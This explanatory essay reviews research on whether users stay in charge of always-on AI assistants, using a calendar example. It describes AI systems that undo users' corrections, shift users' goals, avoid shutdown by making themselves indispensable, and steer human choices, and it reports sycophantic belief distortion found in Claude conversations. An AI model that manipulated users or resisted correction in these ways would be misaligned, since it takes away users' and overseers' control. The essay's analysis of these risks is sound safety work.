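Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, ran such tests on a smaller problem. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and searched for a short prompt that would make the target the model's top choice when placed before the passage. They used Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which are now long out of date. With prompts of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded for over 97% of the tokens that actually came next, and for at least 85% of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely. When the targets came from the full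 range of likelihood, it succeeded for only 46% in Falcon-7b. Some of the least likely tokens still became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer.

These percentages are lower limits, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues also prove an upper limit for a single self-attention layer. The fixed passage contributes part of the layer's output, and some of that contribution may point away from the target. If this misdirected component is larger than *kγ*, no prompt of *k* tokens can cancel it, so the limit grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The value of *γ* depends on the passage, the layer's weights and the largest allowed size of the prompt's vectors.

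An optimised string of tokens is very different from what a person would type. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, tested ordinary requests. They asked models for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, measured the result, and told the model how far off it was, for up to five turns. To estimate the reachable set, they sample many requests and record which outputs appear. If there are *N* possible output ranges, and the tester ignores any that appear with a probability below *p*, then

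*m* ≥ max(*N*, ln(*δ*/*N*)/ln(1 − *p*))

samples are enough to find all the others with a confidence of 1 − *δ*. For 10 ranges, a *p* of 10% and 95% confidence, that is 51 samples from each starting conversation. An output counts as controllable if at least 90% of the starting conversations can reach it.

None of the three small open models tested was fully controllable without examples. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable within five turns, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot, even though the feedback included both the requested formality and the formality they had produced. Control improved with size among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so today's much larger models probably do better. However, a model that can reach every level of formality may still miss the one requested. Without examples, even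 the 14-billion-parameter model missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers.

The two sets of experiments don't conflict, because Bhargava and colleagues looked for any prompt that works, while Cheng and colleagues sampled requests that a user might make. Cheng and colleagues' experiments come closer to measuring the control a user has in practice. If the calendar assistant would leave its user's evenings free only in response to a strange string of characters, free evenings would be in the reachable set, but that would be of little use to her.

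### From one word to several weeks

Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs and extended interactions to future work. A prompt that steers one token has to work only once, immediately, but an instruction that steers an agent over weeks must still have an effect after the agent has done hundreds of other things. Language models can hold only a limited amount of text at a time, so when an agent's working text gets too long, its software typically has a model summarise it and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. An instruction missing from the summary no longer affects the agent unless it exists somewhere else.

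Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch without copying the original, deriving their version from it, or going online. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as instructions about what to build. Salle and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which users' constraints, such as not deleting emails without confirmation, survived about 17% of the time.

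For the two models with the largest context windows, compacting earlier and more often barely changed the scores, because the agents could reread the goal and their progress from files. Similarly, an assistant could still organise a user's weeks well after losing her rule against early meetings. These were coding agents, and a calendar assistant with a separate memory may lose less. Even so, the rule would be safer in a setting that the software reads before every booking than mentioned once in a conversation.

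Amo Alonso and Pavone consider the interaction with the outside world the hardest of their nested levels to control. By the time a person intervenes there, all the inner processes have finished. They therefore want such intervention to be the last line of defence, behind controllers inside the model. One such controller measures a feature, such as negative sentiment, in the model's internal activity and makes the smallest change that returns it to an allowed range. The company that runs the model can install one, but the user normally can't. Nobody has yet combined controllers at all the levels into one coordinated system, and a correction at one level changes the conditions at the others.

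### Acting through the assistance

In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) propose a way to study a user's control without predicting her behaviour. They treat everything between her input and the result, including any learning by the assistant, as one dynamical system that she has to operate. The analysis then shows what she could achieve with any possible input, so it remains valid when she adapts.

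They apply the method to shared autonomy, a technique for robots that help a person steer. The robot has a list of possible goals and estimates from the person's inputs how likely each goal is. It then takes the action with the best expected result. Let *ℓ* be the list of the goals' log-probabilities and *v* the evidence that the latest input gives for each goal. Leaving out a term that only rescales the probabilities, the rule is

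next *ℓ* = *ℓ* + *v*

The robot adds up evidence and never discards any. If someone pursues one goal and then changes her mind, she has to put as much effort into the new goal as she put into the old one before the robot registers the change. If a calendar assistant that works this way has seen 300 equally informative edits in favour of busy weeks, it would take 300 edits in the other direction just to make it undecided.

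Aronson and Short suggest multiplying the old *ℓ* by a factor *k* between 0 and 1 in each round. If *k* is 0.9, the evidence from identical edits levels off at the equivalent of 10 edits, and 7 opposite edits are enough to reverse the assistant's guess, however long the history. However, the assistant also forgets preferences that the user rarely shows, such as keeping the week of her daughter's birthday free.

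The list of goals also limits what the user can reach. In a simplified setting where the robot moves freely through space, Aronson and Short show that it always heads into the region between its listed goals and stays there, whatever the user does. She can stop it anywhere in that region, but only by changing its estimate of her goal. Aronson and Short compare this to driving a car using only the cruise control. If a calendar assistant considered only 45-hour and 55-hour weeks, its user could get 50 hours by giving mixed signals, but she could never get 40.

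This may explain why, according to Aronson and Short, people remain dissatisfied with shared autonomy even when it improves their performance. They haven't tested that explanation on users. The limit applies only to control through the assistant. A user who can edit the calendar directly has another way to reach 40 hours, although an assistant that keeps running may undo her edits.

### One supervisor and thousands of actions

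Even a user whose controls work may have too few of them, a limit W. Ross Ashby expressed as the law of requisite variety. Suppose a meeting can be on time or 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 hours too early, and the user's phone has three buttons, one to leave the meeting alone, one to move it an hour later and one to move it two hours later. She can fully correct only three of the six cases. Even if she only wanted every meeting to be equally early, she would end up with at least two different results, such as half the cases on time and half 3 hours early.

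If each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, a controller that has *R* responses and faces *D* kinds of disturbance cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. To hold the outcome constant, it needs at least as many responses as there are kinds of disturbance.

Suppose an assistant takes 2,000 actions a day and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. About 20 will be wrong, and identifying them takes roughly 162 bits of information. If the user answers 50 requests for approval with yes or no, her answers carry at most 50 bits, so they can't identify every mistake even if she never misjudges a request. If the 50 requests are a random sample, she will see one wrong action every two days on average.

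She can get around the limit with responses that cover many actions at once. A rule against meetings before ten applies to every future booking, though it also blocks the one early meeting she would have wanted. An undo button is more powerful because it returns any unwanted booking to the same earlier state, so the condition behind the formula no longer holds, but she still has to notice the booking before the meeting takes place. Pausing the assistant stops all 2,000 actions, including the 1,980 good ones.

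A second program could check each of the assistant's actions, as Meta's Sentinel does for what Muse sends to the internet. The user and the checker together can respond in many more ways than the user can alone, but the user then depends on the checker's judgement and may never see the mistakes that both the assistant and the checker miss.

### Empowerment as a measure and a goal

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of influence in 2005 that they called empowerment. It treats a person's actions as messages and the later state of the world as what arrives at the other end:

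empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of I(*A*; *S*)

Here I(*A*; *S*) is the mutual information, the number of bits of information the later state *S* gives about the actions *A*, and *p*(*a*) is the probability of choosing each action. The maximum is the capacity of the channel from actions to later states. If nothing is random, this capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can produce. A user who can set her calendar to any of eight hour totals tonight has 3 bits of empowerment over tomorrow's calendar. If an assistant with integral action will return the total to 50 hours by next month whatever she does tonight, tonight's edit gives her zero bits of empowerment over next month's calendar.

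Some researchers want assistants to maximise this quantity for their users, partly because an assistant could do so without guessing what those users want. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a version for writing and programming in which the assistant completes text only as long as a language model can predict the continuation well enough. The assistant then writes the routine parts and leaves the important design decisions to the person.

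More influence is not always useful, however. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps to act. In one version, the assistant blocks every goal but lets her flip one of seven meaningless switches, or none, at each step. That gives her 8 options at each of the three steps, or 9 bits. In the other version, the switches are frozen and she can reach any one of the four goals at any step, or none at all, which makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would give her the switches. A calendar product could similarly offer dozens of colours and notification sounds while keeping every week at 50 hours.

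Measuring how much the outcome reveals about the person's goal solves this problem but creates another. Suppose people use an interface to pursue one of two goals, and it gives them what they want 90% of the time and otherwise fails. If someone swaps the two results, people never get what they want, but the interface still scores 0.9 bits because an observer can infer their goals just as well.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that empowerment is always at least as large as this revealed information, which in turn can't fall below a minimum set by how well people can attain their goals. They base that minimum on a measure of power by Heitzig and Potham:

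power = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^*ζ*

The sum runs over the possible goals, *C*(*g*) is the probability that the person would attain goal *g* if she pursued it, and a larger *ζ* gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably. If four goals are certain to succeed, the power is 2 bits. The board of switches scores minus infinity. This measure ranks both examples correctly, but someone has to list the goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that it would be a safe objective by itself.

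Empowering one person can take power from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, an assistant and a bystander in small grid worlds with movable boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's influence, and compared the bystander's influence with its level under a reference assistant. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the worlds. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. The simulated people never adapt, so the results don't show how often real colleagues would lose influence, or whether they would find a way around the problem.

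*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes combining several people's power in one objective. It also objects that classic empowerment ignores people's limited ability to plan. A user may have a hundred settings that together would give her precise control, but they add little to her real influence if she can't work out what they do.

### How controllable are people?

The same tests apply in the other direction, with the user as the system and the assistant choosing the inputs. Suppose her setpoint *sH* again drifts toward the calendar at a rate *e*, while the assistant adds *u* hours:

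next *x* = *x* + *kH*(*sH* − *x*) + *u*

The rank test's columns are (1, 0) and (1 − *kH*, *e*), so the rank is 2 unless *e* is zero. This means that if she gets used to her calendar at all, an assistant with no limits on its bookings can move both the calendar and what she wants to any values without saying anything to her.

The assistant's actions also have a larger lasting effect than hers. In an example with *kH* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.05, the calendar and her setpoint both start at 40 hours. If the assistant adds one hour once and then does nothing, both settle 20 minutes higher. If it adds an hour every round, both keep rising by 20 minutes per round. Her steady edits had no lasting effect on the assistant with integral action. An anchor such as a contract would make the effect of a single added hour fade and would limit the effect of repeated additions.

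*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) shows that a machine can steer people's choices, at least in simple tasks. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between two options, and before each choice an AI set which options would carry a reward. The AI had to assign the same number of rewards to both options overall while trying to make people choose one of them, the target, more often. It learned to do this by steering a neural network that had been trained to imitate how people choose. Real participants then chose the target option about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

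Equal reward totals did not protect people, because a reward has no effect on someone who doesn't choose the option that carries it. An AI that can predict a person's next choice can meet its quota by placing rewards on the options the person won't choose. In a second task, people had to press a button for some symbols and not press it for others. The AI caused them to make about a quarter more errors by choosing the order of the symbols.

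An assistant that decides when to show suggestions has a similar influence, and its provider has far more data on how people respond. But these participants had little at stake and no reason to suspect anyone was steering them. The AI also failed to steer them to the target option about 30% of the time, even with only two options. The experiment lasted minutes, so it can't show whether a machine could change what someone wants from a working week, or whether the change would last once the steering stopped.

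## What it takes for the user to be meaningfully in charge

Who is in charge depends on more than what each side can change. A user who can delete any meeting might still spend every week as the assistant prefers, while a user who leaves every booking to the assistant might live exactly as she wants. Researchers define control in at least three ways, which lead to different conclusions in cases like these.

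### Three definitions of control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be outcomes that are certain anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. A person in control must be able to set goals and change them later. She needs a working loop in which she senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. She also needs requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to handle whatever gets in her way. The goals of anyone or anything that works for her must serve her own.

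This list doesn't include power over the AI. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep, and a delivery company can get parcels to their addresses without deciding how the driver steers. Chin and colleagues conclude that control always depends on who has it and at what level. A user may control how many hours she works even if she can't predict the order of Tuesday's meetings. She may also have lost control of her total hours despite approving each meeting.

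The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from that debate and argues that having a person in the loop is not enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. Chin and colleagues describe a recent example. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea ran a promotion with a slogan, allegedly produced by an AI tool, that many Koreans took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments.

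Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require two things instead. Under the tracking condition, the system must be one that responds to the relevant human reasons and facts and would still do so if they were different. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Under the tracing condition, an outcome must be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system. Neither condition requires this person to be the user, so a system can be under meaningful human control while it follows the reasons of its designers or of legislators.

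Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, are concerned with power over the AI itself, in the simple case where a person can only ask it to shut down. Let *H* = 0 mean that she asks, *S* = 0 that it shuts down, and *U* the value of the outcome to her, with zero as a neutral level. They call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
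| Obedience | P(*S* = 0 given do(*H* = 0)) = 1 | It always shuts down if she asks |
| Vigilance | If E[*U*] < E[*U* with *S* = 0], given what she knows, then *H* = 0 | It leaves her able to ask whenever stopping would be better |
| Caution | E[*U* with *S* = 0] ≥ 0 | Stopping it does no harm on average |

They prove that such an AI leaves her no worse off than neutral on average. When stopping is better, she asks it to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The average outcome is therefore at least as good as if she always stopped it, and caution guarantees that always stopping it is no worse than neutral on average.

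Caution is on the list because an obedient AI could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose an assistant books so much that the user's week is worth −4 to her, but a week without it would be worth −5 because she no longer knows where anything is. A vigilant user would then keep it running.

To see where the definitions differ, suppose a developer sets every assistant to keep its user to a 40-hour week for the sake of health, and users can't change or stop it. One user wants to work 40 hours. The assistant may well be under meaningful human control by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, since it follows the developer's reasons and the outcome traces back to the developer. The user has no control by Carey and Everitt's definition, because the assistant doesn't stop when she asks. She gets the hours she wants, but this is arguably a foregone conclusion by Chin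 and colleagues' definition, and she couldn't get 35 hours if she changed her mind.

According to Chin and colleagues, the user can be in charge without controlling the assistant. This works as long as she has another way to reach her goal, as the shepherd could herd the sheep on foot. But an always-on assistant acts on the same calendar as she does and may undo her edits. She can leave individual bookings to it, but she needs at least the power to stop it or lock it out of the calendar. This is an inference from the three definitions, which none of the papers applies to such an assistant.

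Being able to stop the assistant isn't enough either. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown-instructable AI could cure cancer and also manipulate someone into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant person would not stop something so useful. Similarly, an assistant that saves its user ten hours of chores could move her setpoint from 40 hours to 50 without her stopping it.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

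*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that people were losing control in practice by analysing about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which is reality distortion. It could pressure her into putting the economy first when she cares more about the forest, which is value judgement distortion. Or it could write a public comment for her that doesn't express her position, which is action distortion.

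One Claude model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for each kind of distortion, from none to severe. In a test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The first step kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, so the analysis missed some of these.

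These ratings measure the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who has great power over a patient's treatment and understanding of the illness but may use it entirely in the patient's interest. In the same way, a break-up message that Claude wrote counts towards potential action distortion even if it says exactly what the user wanted to say. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. The table combines their results with approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study:

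| Distortion | Mild potential | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

By these figures, about 10% of conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion showed signs that it had occurred. For action distortion, the share was about 2%. The true shares are probably higher, since someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the chatbot. But the signs aren't proof of harm, and Anthropic describes them as reasonable evidence without confirmation.

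The rates are per conversation, not per person. If someone had one conversation a day, each with an independent 1 in 1,300 chance of severe potential for reality distortion, the chance of at least one in a year would be about a quarter. The real share of users is probably lower, because such conversations are likely to be concentrated among fewer people. The study didn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so its data can't show the real share.

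Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. Users mostly asked for the responses they received. Reality distortion usually occurred through sycophantic validation, and most of these conversations escalated as users built on each confirmation, much as in the belief spirals. With value judgements and actions, users more often kept returning for another verdict or another message to send. Anthropic therefore considers reducing sycophancy necessary but not sufficient, since users were voluntarily giving up judgement and Claude was going along with it.

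The study also tracked four amplifying factors, which don't amount to disempowerment by themselves. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment to the AI in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500, and severe deference to the AI as an authority in 1 in 3,900. Both potential and apparent distortion tended to be more common when any of these factors was more severe. This is a correlation, and a person in crisis may both seek more guidance and be more easily misled.

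### Ratings and trends

In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average for conversations with signs that a value judgement or action had actually been distorted. People who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A developer that trained on these ratings would risk repeating OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o.

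Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts what people will prefer and supplies a reward in training. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering behaviour, then selected the answer to each prompt that the preference model scored highest. The selected answers were about as disempowering as answers chosen at random. The preference model's reward was better than raw ratings would suggest, but it did little to discourage the behaviour.

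In the rated sample, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talk about can't explain the whole trend. People may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or better models may have drawn fewer complaints about basic failures, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the sample. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

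All this evidence comes from a chatbot that responded only when people asked it something. An assistant with standing permission to send messages could distort someone's actions even if the transcript contained no request for a script, so the same method might miss the distortion.

### Fifty-one people who felt more capable

People who use AI every day often say that it gives them more control over their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Google funded the study. The participants recorded video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices, and 12 of them later gave follow-up interviews.

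Most often, people felt more able to shape their lives. They felt better at finishing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with others and, less often, navigating institutions. These gains mattered more to them than errors did. A chatbot promised Rhonda, a business owner, a presentation for investors and failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had helped her escape a religious cult.

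Many participants also feared becoming dependent. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself "You're getting dumb." People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains in agency and used AI for the most sensitive matters. Participants with little self-confidence sometimes got stuck, like Lila, who revised emails over and over and then blamed herself for the wasted time. Some confident people with fairly stable lives noticed no gain.

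Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or may reduce people's abilities later. They chose a small sample of early adopters to interview, and interviews can't establish what caused a change in someone's life.

The two studies may partly describe the same thing, although their findings seem to conflict. Vulnerable users had the most potential for distortion in one, and people with unstable lives felt the largest gains in the other. One participant, Angela, credited AI with helping her leave her partner. If a chatbot had simply told her to leave, Sharma and colleagues' method would probably have flagged the conversation. Whether she was more in charge afterwards depends on whether leaving fitted her values, which neither study could check independently. Feeling capable and potential for distortion are therefore both weak evidence of whether a user is in charge.

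### Five candidate conditions

The definitions and the results from the calendar example suggest five conditions for the user to be in charge:

| Condition | Support in the papers | Support from the calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant doesn't set her goal | Chin and colleagues require goal-setting; Sharma and colleagues require values of her own | A setpoint that drifts towards the calendar can end at the assistant's target |
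| Her corrections last | Carey and Everitt require obedience, but only to shutdown | Integral action cancels steady edits |
| She can find out what the assistant aims for | Carey and Everitt require vigilance | Several different aims can produce the same 48-hour week |
| She has time to react | Chin and colleagues require sensing and acting often enough | Late corrections can make the calendar swing |
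| She can take over | Carey and Everitt require caution | Without a way to take over, she can't afford to pause the assistant |

The papers support the general ideas, but applying them to always-on assistants and combining them are both inferences. Nobody has shown that the five conditions together are enough or that a user needs all of them. Each condition is also a matter of degree, and there is no theory of how much of each is enough.

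The first condition must allow the assistant some influence, since even a helpful reminder has some. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which a decision must come from a process that is the person's own. The theory excludes brainwashing and strong nudging but not ordinary advice. Many kinds of influence fall between these, and limits like those of Kanwal and Tran would have to cover them.

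### Willing deference

Suppose two users never edit their calendars. One would cut her week back to 40 hours if it reached 55, while the other would accept any number of hours. Their records are identical, but the tracking condition distinguishes them because it depends on what would happen if the facts or a person's reasons were different.

Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as disempowering by itself. Children properly defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. On Chin and colleagues' view, the first user has handed over the scheduling but remains in control at a higher level. The second user seems to have handed over the goal as well. She may have chosen that freely, but she is in charge only in that she could take the goal back, and she might never notice a reason to. An assistant could check by occasionally asking her,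 before it shows her the calendar, how many hours she wants.

### A request to resist

A user might tell her assistant, "Don't let me take on weekend work, even if I ask you to." If she asks anyway, refusing and complying each go against something she said. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition favours the latest instruction, at least when that instruction is to shut down. Chin and colleagues' hierarchy of goals could favour the earlier one if free weekends matter more to her than one project, but Chin and colleagues also require that she can change her goals.

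Letting the assistant decide which request expresses her real wishes is risky. Carey and Everitt describe a type of AI that learns what people want from their behaviour and may ignore the instructions of someone who is less than rational. An assistant with a target of 50 hours could similarly treat a request for 40 as a moment of weakness, especially if she once told it not to let her slack off.

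A waiting period is probably the best compromise. If she asks for weekend work, the assistant could wait 24 hours and then act on the request if she still wants it. She still makes the final decision, but only after an impulse has had time to pass. She should set the delay herself, give it an expiry date, and exempt the command to stop the assistant. The drawbacks are that some offers expire overnight and late corrections can destabilise a calendar.

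### An assistant that always agrees

An assistant that does whatever its user asks can influence her decisions by reinforcing her beliefs, even though it seems to meet all five conditions. It has no goal of its own to impose or conceal, and it never undoes her corrections. But if she believes she can manage 55 hours a week, it tells her she's right and fills the calendar. She then works 55 hours because of a belief that it helped to maintain.

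This case shows that the list is incomplete, because knowing what the assistant aims for isn't enough if the user is wrong about her own situation. The tracking condition covers this, since it requires a system to respond to facts as well as to people's reasons. Reality distortion was also the most common severe kind in the Claude study. The third condition should therefore require that the user have accurate enough information about both the assistant and her own life. The assistant doesn't have to supply all of it. A friend who notices that she looks exhausted could help, as long as she doesn't ask the assistant whether the friend is right.

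### A user who has lost the skill

After two years with an assistant, a user may no longer be able to plan a busy week without it. Sharma and colleagues compare some lost skills to navigating by the stars, which hardly anyone needs now that GPS exists. They consider the loss of a skill disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. Chin and colleagues also accept the loss of a skill if the person gains others that make them more capable overall with AI.

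Both views suggest separating the ability to schedule from the ability to recognise a bad schedule. She can lose the ability to schedule and still meet the fifth condition, because a colleague, a human assistant or a rival product could take over. It is worse if she can no longer recognise a bad schedule, because then she won't know when to call for a replacement. The replacement also has to be ready when the old assistant fails, so she can't rely on one that needs two months to learn her commitments.

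### Pauses and limits

A pause gives the user time to react and lets her see what her calendar does without the assistant. She loses the assistant's help in the meantime, and the pause can backfire if the assistant keeps adding up missed hours. For example, the assistant with integral action aims for 50 hours, has a gain of 0.4 and adds a tenth of its running total of missed hours to each correction. She pauses it when the total is zero and works 40 hours for ten rounds. If the total keeps growing during the pause, it reaches 100, and when she restarts the assistant, the calendar jumps to 54 hours in one round and 63 in the next unless she intervenes. If the total stays at zero during the pause, the calendar goes to 44 and then 47. Control engineers call this build-up integral windup. An assistant that kept making notes about a user's "unproductive" weeks during a pause might produce something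 similar, so a pause should stop the assistant's learning as well as its bookings.

Limiting the assistant's authority can make the user's corrections last. Suppose the same assistant may add at most 2 hours per round, and the user removes half of whatever exceeds 40. The calendar then settles at 44 hours, where she removes 2 hours each round and the assistant adds 2 back. Without the limit, it would return to 50. But if she removes only a tenth of the excess, the calendar ends at 50 with or without the limit, because the assistant needs to add only 1 hour per round to keep it there. The limit also applies when she wants the assistant's help. If a manager adds 3 hours per round and the assistant can remove only 2, she has to deal with the remaining hour herself.

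Limits on the rate of change give her time to catch mistakes, provided they match how often she looks. An assistant that can change 3 hours a day can be at most 3 hours off if she checks every morning, but up to 21 hours off if she checks once a week. A safer limit would let it change 3 hours and then make it wait until she has reviewed them. But it would then stop working when she is too busy to look, which is probably when she needs it most.

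Chin and colleagues recommend that organisations give an AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps, with a fallback in case it does worse than what it replaced. They cite the payments company Klarna, which used an AI to answer most customer service chats. The AI handled routine questions quickly, but service got worse in unusual cases and the company had to start hiring people again. A user could take similar steps by letting her assistant only make proposals at first, then book short meetings, and later whole days. This protects her ability to take over, but it delays the benefits, and success with short meetings may be weak evidence of how the assistant will handle a family emergency.

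### Time without the assistant

Other measures protect the user's goals. Chin and colleagues suggest that people write down their goals before they use AI extensively, regularly reconsider them without its input, schedule time offline, and keep track of what they delegate and for how long. A note from January that says "40 hours, home by six" would make it easier to notice a drift by June. These suggestions are starting points for discussion and have not been tested. They take effort, and Chin and colleagues acknowledge that children and people with severe psychological difficulties may need someone else's help. Users can also stick to a goal because they wrote it down, even when they have good reasons to abandon it.

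A trial week without the assistant can help meet several conditions at once. It shows her how many hours she chooses by herself and whether she can still manage alone. If her calendar changes a lot, she also gets some evidence of what the assistant was doing, though a week is short and her manager's invitations may have changed too. She should tell colleagues about the trial and keep the assistant available for emergencies, because gaps in her skills could otherwise cause problems such as a missed flight.

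Occasional trials are much better at detecting lost skill than at preventing it. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, if skills fade twice as fast as people learn them, someone who did her own scheduling one week in twelve would eventually keep about 4% of full skill. Doing it every other week would preserve only a third. The model is too simple to base a schedule on, but these results suggest that maintaining a skill takes far more time than testing it. A trial is easiest to fit into a quiet week in August, but it reveals the least then because almost anyone can manage an empty calendar.
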